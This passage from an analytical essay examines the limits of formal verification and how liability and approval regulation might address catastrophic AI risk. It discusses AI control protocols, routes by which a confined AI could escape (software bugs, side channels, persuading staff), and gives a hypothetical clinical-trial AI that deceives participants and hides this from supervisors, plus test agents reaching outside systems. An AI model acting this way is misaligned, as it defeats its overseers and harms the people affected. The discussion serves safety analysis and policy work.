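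The seL4 kernel contained the damage. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, explain that seL4 ran on the mission computer, which handled outside communication and equipment such as cameras, and kept the programs there apart. The flight computer ran an unproved commercial operating system, which the team accepted because only the mission computer had contact with the outside world. A proof about one small kernel therefore protected a lot of unproved code. This supports the cheaper rule for the insulin pump, which is to prove the controller and prove that the app cannot interfere with it.

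These trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers added authentication, changed the processor and reorganised the software as well as proving properties of it. A careful redesign without proofs might also have kept the hackers out for six weeks. A hostile government could spend far longer trying to break in, and *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents an attack model that still threatens drones built this way.

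### Errors at the edge of the proved part

Every proved program eventually exchanges data with something unproved, such as a network or a disk. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent even if messages arrive late or computers fail. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code, feeding it faulty network traffic and files, and checking whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others.

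| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request by adding a line break |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out the same request twice |

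Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the project and searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, but found none. By contrast, the bug reports filed over one year for four widely used systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unproved systems were much larger and had far more users. But the lack of protocol bugs matches the CompCert result.

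The build tool bug matters most for a regulator that plans to rerun companies' proofs. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed as soon as it started. The verifier then printed a line reporting no errors, followed by a line reporting that the prover had died. The build tool stopped reading after the first line, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted something false. A regulator with that installation would have approved everything, and the checks would have taken about as long as usual, so nobody would have suspected a problem. The regulator could easily have caught this by occasionally giving the tool a false proof and checking that the tool rejected it.

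The researchers also built a set of tests focused on the few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. So if a regulator excuses companies from testing in return for a proof, it should still require tests of those lines.

seL4 has an edge too. Its proof assumes that the 600 lines of assembly code are correct, along with roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel and the instructions that manage the processor's caches. It also assumes that no device writes directly into memory it should not touch, which many network cards and disk controllers could do if a faulty driver told them to. And seL4 enforces whatever permissions the system's designer has set up. If the Little Bird's designer had mistakenly given the camera software access to the flight controls, the kernel would have allowed it, exactly as proved.

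Verified cryptography has had similar problems. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* describes the record of Cryspen, which maintains verified libraries used in work such as the messaging app Signal's move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Over several years of use, bugs appeared in the specifications and in the unverified code around the libraries, such as the parts that adapt them to different processors, but not in the verified components. This account is second-hand, and Nethermind and Cryspen both earn money from proofs, but it agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found independently. The location of a bug may not matter much to users, since a fault in the code around an encryption routine can expose a message as easily as a fault in the routine.

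### A wrong or incomplete specification

In 2005, Stanford researchers published a proof about the handshake in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. In this handshake, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a secret key, and the proof showed that nobody else could learn the key. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that still let an eavesdropper read traffic on many devices.

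The KRACK attack makes a device reuse encryption masks without revealing the key. The device installs the key when it receives the third handshake message and starts a counter at zero. It combines the key and counter to make a fresh mask for each packet. The access point resends the third message if it gets no reply, so the attacker blocks the reply. When the message arrives again, the device reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, so it repeats the masks.

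Reusing an encryption mask is dangerous, as an example with single digits shows. Suppose a cipher encrypts a digit by adding the mask and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With a mask of 7, the digit 3 becomes 0 and the digit 5 becomes 2. An attacker who knows that the first digit was 3 can work out that the mask is 7, and then that the second digit was 5, because 5 plus 7 ends in 2. Real packets often begin with predictable text, so attackers usually know some of the original data.

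The Stanford theorem was still true after KRACK because the key had stayed secret. The theorem did not cover when a device should install the key.

Something similar happened to Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange whose smart contracts manage shared pools of money. On 3 November 2025 attackers took about $128 million, according to the security firm Cyvers, cited in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine blockchains. Balancer had paid for verification, and Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) describes three months of work with Certora's automatic prover. That work found bugs and covered the type of pool that the attackers later emptied.

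The flaw was in the rounding. When a customer asked to take out an exact amount of a currency, the contract multiplied that amount by a conversion rate, rounded the result down and used it to work out the payment. At a rate of 1.05, a customer who took out 19 of the smallest possible units should have paid for 19.95, but the contract charged for 19, almost 5 per cent too little. For a customer who took out 19 billion units, the rounding could cost the pool at most one unit. The programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

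According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Balancer let traders temporarily owe a pool some of the pool's own shares. The attackers used such shares to buy nearly everything in a pool, then traded the tiny amounts that were left, where the rounding mattered. Each trade took a little value from the pool, which lowered the price of its shares. The attackers then bought back the shares they owed at a much lower price and kept the difference.

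In 2022 Certora had proved that users never hold more shares than exist, and that nobody can create a share without adding money to the pool. Both properties are sensible, but neither covers what happens in a single trade. Certora now names two properties that would have exposed the fault: swapping one currency for another and back should never make a profit, and no operation should lower the value of a share. It admits that its simplified version of the pool's arithmetic can hide small rounding errors, much as Bentley's proof of binary search missed the midpoint fault because it treated integers as unlimited.

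It's unclear whether anyone could have proved those two properties in 2022. For the newer version of Balancer, Certora proved the property about swapping back and forth only for a simplified pool, because the real calculations were too complex for its tool. Certora's explanation of the failure concerns its own work, though Trail of Bits, another security company, refers readers to it for the cause.

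A regulator can catch some weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables small pieces of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the proof still passes, nothing in the specification depends on the missing piece. They used the tool to show that IronFleet's specification would accept a version without the code that ignores repeated requests, though the tool needed up to about 8,000 attempts to find the right combination of changes. A specification that accepts a search that always answers −1 would fail the same test. Balancer's specification would probably fail it too, since someone who reversed the rounding direction and saw the proofs still pass would have known that they did not cover it.

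*Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024) also proposes testing specifications, on the grounds that nobody can prove one correct. Ultimately, someone has to decide what the software is for.

Nobody has written a formal specification for most software. Dodds argues in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are unusual in having one. He says that verifying all of GCC within a year would be absurdly expensive but we know how to do it, whereas nobody could say what it would mean to verify a web browser.

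His main example is PDF, which has a published standard and reader software on billions of devices. Galois spent several years trying to specify it for DARPA. Most files in a large collection neither clearly followed the standard nor were clearly faulty. People tend to blame the software when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. The finished specification matched neither what readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

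A regulator could require a proof that no file can make a PDF reader write outside its own memory, but not a proof that the reader is correct. A rule for ordinary software would probably have to be limited to general properties like memory safety, so it would have caught the Heartbleed bug but not the one in Balancer.

### Hardware and side channels

Software proofs rely on a model of the machine, and real processors do things the model leaves out. A side channel reveals a secret through a system's physical behaviour, such as how long an operation takes or how much power it uses. seL4's confidentiality proof shows that one program cannot read another's data without permission, but it does not cover what a program could learn from timing.

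Meltdown, a flaw in most Intel processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, used timing in this way. To save time, the processors started on later instructions before they had checked that earlier ones were allowed. An attacking program worked as follows:

1. It asked for one byte of the kernel's memory, which it had no right to read, and used the value to choose one of 256 places in its own memory to read next.
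2. The processor noticed the violation and cancelled both steps, but it had already copied the chosen place into its cache, a small and very fast memory.
3. The program measured how long it took to read each of the 256 places. If number 83 was the fastest, the secret byte was 83.

A kernel could be proved to keep its memory private and still leak it, because a forbidden read has no effect in a typical processor model. The seL4 developers had to add a defence against such leaks to their version for Intel processors.

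Proofs can cover some side channels. The developers of HACL* proved that their code never uses a secret to decide which instruction to run next or which part of memory to read, which rules out many timing attacks. But this proof depends on a model of the processor and does not protect against an attacker who measures the chip's power use.

Fisher and colleagues say HACMS concentrated on remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once, because physical attacks usually require someone to get close to each device. A regulator could reasonably make the same choice for insulin pumps, but it would be a poor choice for bank cards, because thieves can get as many as they like and take them apart.

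### Stolen keys and deceived staff

The HACMS proofs guaranteed that a drone would obey only authorised users, but an attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can still fly it. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defence against this. They assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to give it. Attackers can also jam the radio, so the team specified what the drone should do if it loses contact.

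Nethermind estimates that about 80 per cent of the money stolen in the cryptocurrency industry last year was taken through routes outside the code on the blockchain, such as stolen keys and tricked employees. In February 2025, for example, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, and changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. The staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the smart contract executed the transaction they had authorised.

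Nethermind puts total losses at around $3.5 billion and the share from faulty code at 15 to 20 per cent, or roughly $500 million to $700 million. Perfect proofs of all the code could have saved at most that amount. The actual savings would be lower, since some faults would lie in the specifications, and thieves who could no longer exploit code would probably spend more time deceiving people. Nethermind sells proofs, so it might exaggerate the share from faulty code but has little reason to understate it.

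Thieves can also alter a program after engineers have proved it correct. Nethermind therefore ties each proof to a fingerprint of the finished program, so anyone can check that they are running the proved version. A regulator could require this at almost no cost.

### Trained AI models

Engineers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour on examples is good enough, not by writing it line by line, so nobody has a design to compare it with. In his 2023 post, Dougherty argued that the specification gap is a greater danger here than any mismatch between an AI system and its specification, because what people care about is too complicated to write down precisely.

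A hospital AI required to keep every patient's pain score below 3 out of 10 could meet that target by keeping everyone unconscious. If the hospital adds a rule that patients must be awake for 12 hours a day, the AI may look for a drug that leaves them awake but unable to report pain. A person would know what the hospital meant, but a system that searches hard for any solution that meets the specification will tend to find the cases its writers overlooked.

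Proving things about the model itself also seems out of reach. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues published a method for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Dougherty sees the result as close to negative, because the computation the proofs required grew almost with the cube of the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). If it grew with the full cube, doubling the width would require eight times as much computation, and going from a width of 32 to 16,384 would require about 134 million times as much, even for a toy task with an exact right answer.

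Supporters of provable safety mostly agree that proving the model itself correct is impractical. In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed treating powerful AI as untrusted and checking what it produces. The AI would have to supply a proof with each program or action, and a simple checker, or gatekeeper, would let through only those proven to meet the safety specification. Nobody would have to understand how the AI found the proof.

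David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general version in 2024. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI's actions will stay within them. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin changes blood sugar, and the specification would set safe limits. The verifier might then show that the chance of leaving those limits is below one in a million per year. The guarantee depends on the world model, so if the model leaves out how a fever changes the patient's response to insulin, the true risk could be much higher.

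Omohundro has also answered the objection about synthetic DNA from the FAR.AI talk. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic way to judge which sequences are safe for humans. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the gatekeeper would check that the machine makes nothing else. This is stricter than checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences, since it also blocks dangerous sequences that nobody has recognised. It would also block most new research until the board had approved the sequences it needs.

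Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that such guarantees cannot extend far into the physical world. His main objections were:

- Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of rules that could be written as symbols.
- The most serious threats from AI, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model in the necessary detail.
- Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state of a human body or a city precisely enough to use it.
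- AI will probably not make this modelling much easier until it is already dangerous.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have laws that cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that every branch of engineering has simplified models and design rules that work. He added that people do not need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician by 2026.

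He was roughly right on that last point, judging by the xv6 proof and others this year. But Dickson's objections mostly concern models of the world, which cheaper proofs do not supply. Other commenters disputed the argument from physics. One pointed out that nobody can work out from the basic laws how water freezes under pressure without first having seen it happen. Engineers get round this by testing real materials and building in large safety margins for whatever they can't model. Those margins work well against weather and wear, but they might not work against an intelligent opponent who looks for a condition they don't cover.

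A commenter who favours proving software correct argued that it is possible to prove that a program does what its owner wants, even under attack, but much harder to prove that it will not harm anyone else. For example, an AI could send ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every other system the AI might reach.

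Omohundro would deal with this by proving the systems that might be attacked, including software, cryptography, hardware and even social institutions. This vast amount of work would have to be nearly complete, since an AI could attack whatever remained unproved. Another commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could also build its own equipment in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. In his eventual solution, every AI runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that exists is the most dangerous.

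Omohundro and Dickson both accept that a proof about software is valuable if an adversary can reach the system only by sending it data. They disagree about cases where the adversary can also act on the physical world or on people. Omohundro expects usable models in those cases, and Dickson does not. The record of proved systems so far favours Dickson, because the KRACK and Balancer attacks both succeeded despite proofs about purely digital systems, which are far easier to model than a human body.

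### Proof as one layer of defence

Dougherty took a middle position in a later post. He still dismisses attempts to prove an AI model correct, but he thinks proofs can make the world harder for a dangerous AI to attack. He compares security to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes and the aim is that no hole runs through the whole stack. A proof makes one slice nearly solid and leaves the others unchanged.

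Proofs can help secure ordinary infrastructure. A researcher who studies how to control untrustworthy AI told Dougherty that his own survival plan depended heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to other computers, and asked him to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty suggests that the risk from very advanced AI could justify much more hardening than ordinary crime does. A power grid might be worth proving secure to a standard no electricity company would pay for today.

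Proofs could also help contain an AI. Under the protocol he describes, an AI could affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by its human overseers. He calls this a bet that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it can cause a catastrophe. He admits that a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape through a side channel.

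A rough calculation shows the value of such a layer. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of escaping through a bug in its confinement software and an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping through a side channel or by persuading an employee. Its total chance of escape is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 per cent. A proof that removes every software bug lowers this to 10 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because an AI that can't escape through the software might try harder by other routes, but the proof would still help.

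Dougherty's protocol works best for pure functions, programs such as binary search that compute an answer from their input and change nothing else. He thinks proofs about programs with wider effects are still a very long way off. Yet an AI that does real work will need to send messages, spend money and change files. A proof could confine these actions to approved channels, but nobody knows how to specify what makes a message honest or a payment wise.

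| Threat | What a proof covers | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding errors met by chance | Every input to the proved code | Errors in code that nobody proved |
| Coding errors that attackers look for | The same errors, however hard attackers search | Every route that does not need a coding error |
| Errors at the edge of the proved part | Nothing, because the proof assumes this part works | Faults in connecting code, start-up code and verification tools, many of which tests can find |
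| A wrong specification | Only the properties that someone wrote down | Missing properties, as at Balancer, and software that nobody can specify |
| Hardware and side channels | Some timing leaks, if the model of the processor includes them | Flaws like Meltdown, and physical attacks |
| Stolen keys and deceived staff | Refusal of anyone without the right credentials | Anyone who steals the credentials or tricks their owner |
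| Trained AI models | The software around the model, and outputs that have a clear specification | The model's own behaviour, and harms that nobody can specify |

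## What can regulation do about a disaster that leaves nobody to punish?

Dougherty's argument ends with two separate claims about a disaster with no survivors. The first is that the threat of punishment cannot deter a company from causing one. The second is that a rule that prevents most failures may not save anyone in the end, because humanity has to be lucky every time.

### Why penalties weaken as the harm grows

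Economists have studied a milder form of the punishment problem for decades. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares two ways of controlling dangerous activities. Liability lets a firm act as it likes but makes it pay for any harm it causes, while safety regulation requires it to take certain precautions before it acts. Shavell argues that the choice between them should depend on four things: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

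A software company usually knows its product better than a regulator does, which favours liability. Courts also deal only with cases where something went wrong, whereas a regulator has to look at every product. But people may be unable to show whose software harmed them, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company owns, which both favour regulation. Shavell thought societies choose fairly sensibly on the whole, leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health or the environment.

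Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million.

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that care, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Society is best off when x + p(x) × L is as small as possible. But a firm whose assets, y, are less than L can't pay more than y. If it is neutral about risk and liable for all the harm it causes, it will minimise x + p(x) × y instead.

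Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs a project that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Proofs and other assurance would cost $200 million and cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. They would prevent an average of $900 million of damage, so they are worth buying. But the company can lose no more than its $1 billion, so they would save it an average of only $9 million, and it doesn't buy them.

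A negligence rule gives a firm more reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence but must still pay under strict liability. If the $200 million of assurance only halved the risk, a company would need assets of $40 billion before the assurance was worth buying under strict liability, and $20 billion under a negligence rule. The company with $1 billion would refuse in both cases.

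If nobody survives, no court can collect a penalty, so the expected penalty is zero however rich the company is. Dougherty is therefore right about any punishment that depends on the disaster happening.

His objection does not apply to approval regulation, though. An FDA-style regulator can refuse permission before a disaster happens, and it can punish a company for proceeding without permission even if no harm results. Suppose the penalty for an unapproved project is the company's entire $1 billion, and inspectors catch half of the companies that try. The expected penalty is $500 million, which is more than the assurance costs. If the same penalty were imposed only after a disaster, it would cost the company an average of $10 million. Shavell also suggests criminal penalties for people whose assets are too small for fines to deter them, and prison sentences could likewise be imposed for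 breaking the approval rule.

This works only if inspectors find the breach before the disaster and the rule requires the right precautions. Shavell warns that safety regulation is limited by the authority's ability to devise good rules, and that it doesn't make firms pay for the risk that remains. After assurance, the project in the example still causes $100 million of damage on average. A company that could earn $50 million from it would go ahead, because it only has to follow the rules.

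Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that it is generally better to use both, because regulators know too little about the risks and liability is too weak when firms might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. That seems right for survivable software failures, but liability cannot work after a disaster with no survivors, so the only tools left are required precautions and penalties for skipping them.

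### Why fear of the disaster may not be enough

The people who run an AI company would also die in the disaster, which should worry them more than a fine. But Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race, this fear may not change what they do.

In a simplified version of his argument, two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI. The first to deploy it wins a prize worth $100 billion, and the other gets nothing. There is a 20 per cent chance that the AI causes a catastrophe, which would cost each company $1 trillion. A company that deploys first has an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 billion and a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion, so it loses $120 billion on average. If it waits, its rival deploys, and it loses $200 billion on average because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. So it deploys, although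 both companies would be better off if neither did.

A worse catastrophe doesn't deter companies from deploying. If it would cost each company $10 trillion, deploying loses an average of $1,920 billion and waiting loses $2,000 billion. Deploying is still better by $80 billion, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

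The result depends on the strong assumptions that the rival is certain to deploy, that its AI is just as dangerous, and that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan mentions earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back safely if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. They model the choice before the race begins, whereas Tan models it once the race is under way.

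If a rule requires both a company and its rival to get prior approval, the company can wait for approval without letting the rival get ahead. This may be a better argument for prior approval than deterrence, but it fails if the rule doesn't cover the rival.

Tan prefers two other remedies. One is to hold the company that deploys the software liable for the catastrophe. In his model, though, the liability has to be twice what the catastrophe would cost each company, and no company could pay that. The other is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give half of it to the loser, each company would expect $40 billion from the prize whether it came first or second, and neither would gain by hurrying.

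### Charging companies for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, accepts that ordinary damages cannot deal with catastrophes. He writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes collecting damages earlier, from companies whose AI causes a small harm that could easily have been a huge one.

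Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial and cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury decides that deploying this AI carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

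American courts would find this difficult because they normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make the award a high multiple of the compensation, which here would be 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He answers the objection that juries cannot estimate such risks by arguing that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before anyone has seen how the AI fails.

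The $2 billion award is also enough only if every equally risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in four does, companies expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by four, but many companies could not pay $8 billion. The problem is worse in the race, where a 20 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe leads to a $200 billion award under Weil's method. That is more than the $80 billion advantage of deploying first, but very few companies could pay it.

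The main weakness of Weil's method, which he acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024), is that it fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to come with warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. He also accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. An AI that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would cause no earlier accident for a court to rule on.

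Insurance could bring in another party with money at stake. Weil suggests requiring companies to buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous, which would stop any company that cannot convince an insurer from deploying. This amounts to approval regulation with an insurer in place of the regulator. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful they are. If it can't, firms take no care, because they lose nothing in an accident. Proofs could help here, since an insurer can easily rerun a proof but would struggle to judge how well a company trains its staff.

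In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the companies it insures, to cover a few major AI developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks this would need a law, which should also stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research.

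Lawfare has published a different proposal, under which the leading AI companies would jointly pay for any catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover. If five companies had $50 billion each and one caused $150 billion of damage, it would pay its $50 billion and the other four would pay $25 billion each. Each company would then have good reason to monitor the others.

Both schemes make companies care about larger disasters than they otherwise would, but only up to a certain size. An insurer will never have to pay a claim after human extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts whose median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused, extinction-level event was 5 per cent, though such estimates are opinions rather than measurements.

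### When one failure is enough

Invented numbers make Dougherty's point about luck easier to judge. Suppose companies and governments run 20 risky projects a year, and the outcomes are independent. Each project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster without assurance and a 0.1 per cent chance with it.

With no rule, each of the 20 projects has a 99 per cent chance of going well in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. If every project complies with a rule that requires assurance, the chance is 2.0 per cent. If all but one comply, it is 2.9 per cent.

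| Projects outside the rule | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance of disaster within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 67% |
| All 20 (no rule) | 18.2% | 87% |

Even with one project outside it, the rule cuts the ten-year risk from 87 per cent to 25 per cent. That is still a terrible risk, but it is a large improvement. Dougherty's remark could give the false impression that an incomplete defence is worthless.

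But the one outsider, a twentieth of the projects, accounts for about a third of the yearly risk. Better assurance for the other 19 cannot make up for this, because even if they were perfectly safe, the outsider would still have a 9.6 per cent chance of causing a disaster within ten years.

The outsider also matters more as assurance improves. If assurance divides each project's risk by r and there are n projects, one outsider raises the total risk by a fraction of roughly (r − 1) / n, which is 45 per cent when r is 10 and n is 20. If better proofs raised r to 100, the yearly risk would be 0.2 per cent with full compliance and about 1.2 per cent with one outsider, nearly six times as high. At that point a regulator would do better to get the outsider to comply than to ask everyone else for stronger proofs.

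Dougherty is right that small risks add up. A hundred years of full compliance carries about the same risk, 86 per cent, as ten years with no rule. So the rule only delays the disaster unless people use the extra time to make the projects safer. To keep the risk over ten years below 1 per cent, each project's chance of disaster would have to be about one in 20,000, which is 20 times lower than with full compliance in the example.

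This assumes that the assurance addresses whatever would cause the disaster, but a proof leaves the specification gap open. Suppose coding errors account for 0.3 percentage points of each project's 1 per cent risk, and the AI's own behaviour accounts for the other 0.7. If proofs removed every coding error and did nothing else, the yearly risk with full compliance would be 13.1 per cent, not 2.0 per cent.

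If the disaster had nothing to do with coding errors, the 0.1 per cent figure would be wrong and the rule would achieve nothing. If the rule also made companies feel safe enough to run 30 projects a year instead of 20, it would raise the yearly risk from 18.2 to 26 per cent.

The projects may not be independent either, since many could rely on the same proof checker or the same faulty specification. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the approved method is useless for everybody, the ten-year risk with full compliance rises from 18 to about 22 per cent. That is a smaller increase than one outsider causes, but a regulator could reduce it by accepting more than one method.

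### Approval before sale or before training

Approval before sale comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing. In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems while being tested, and one of them broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of each project's 1 per cent yearly risk arise during training and testing, and 0.6 after release. A rule that cuts only the risk after release by nine-tenths leaves each project with a risk of 0.46 per cent. The yearly risk across 20 projects is then 8.8 per cent, more than four times what it would be if the rule cut the risk at both stages by nine-tenths.

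A rule about sales could also increase the danger during testing, because firms under approval regulation test more. Extra testing is a clear benefit for most products, but it gives an AI agent that might break out of its test environment more chances to do so, unless the regulator also sets rules for how to run the tests.

The FDA has a version of this problem with drugs, because a trial can injure the people who take part, so its control starts before the trials do. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug must have Investigational New Drug status before it can be studied in the United States. The first trials look for basic toxicity in healthy people, and later ones look at safety and effectiveness in patients. Their definition of approval regulation covers such early control, because the regulator's veto can apply to any later activity, such as a sale, a larger trial or a longer training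 run.

A company can't test a model before training begins, but it could show that the place where it will train the model is secure. Its evidence could include a proof that the model can reach the internet only through an approved channel, which is the kind of proof the SAFE AI Act's standards might require. It could also include tests of the unproved software around that channel. Once the model has some abilities, the company could test those too before continuing the training.

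In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue, though this is only a proposal. A safety case suits this stage because it can combine such a proof with test results and an account of who can stop the run. It can't include a proof that the model will not try to escape, since nobody can specify that. A safety case can also be worthless if nobody examines it critically, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft, so much depends on whether someone outside the company can reject it.

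An approval rule for training runs would need a threshold, or every student project would need approval. If the threshold were based on computing power, the regulator would have to keep lowering it as algorithms became more efficient.

### Projects beyond the regulator's reach

The outsider in the example could be a small company that ignores the rule, but it is more likely to be in another country, where the rule does not apply. Weil points out that strict liability in one country may push AI development into others. A foreign developer is still liable if it harms people in the strict country, but courts there may be unable to collect if the developer has no significant assets within their reach. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but he thinks one between the United States and China might not be feasible.

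Approval regulation has a similar weakness. It gives a country influence over foreign companies that want to sell to its people, but little over companies that sell nothing there. This hardly matters for drugs, since a foreign drug that isn't sold in America does little harm to Americans. But an AI agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory can reach computers anywhere.

In the example, a project that moves abroad to avoid the rule goes back to a 1 per cent risk. Even if half of the projects left, the yearly risk would be 10.5 per cent, still well below the 18.2 per cent with no rule. The rule does harm only if moving makes projects more dangerous than they were before the rule. If each project that left had a 3 per cent risk, because its new country had less experience or weaker security, seven departures would raise the total risk above 18.2 per cent.

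Governments may run some of the projects themselves. Weil expects liability to have little effect on these projects, because the law often shields governments from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. He thinks nationalisation would also weaken most forms of administrative regulation. A regulator can hardly threaten to close its own government's most important military project. Liability may also fail to prevent theft, since a company may be unable to protect its model from a foreign state's hackers, however large the penalty. Weil therefore accepts that some direct rules and government help with security may be necessary.

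An agreement between governments would have to rely on inspection. Proofs might make inspection a little easier, because each side could rerun the other's. But each side would also have to know that the proved program was the one running in the other country's data centre and that no second data centre existed, and a proof cannot establish either.

Tan expects such inspections to slow a race during development but to become unstable near the end. A country that is almost finished gains the most by breaking the agreement, and its rivals, knowing this, may break it first. He thinks a promise to share the prize would reduce the danger, because a country that expects a large share anyway has less to gain by cheating.
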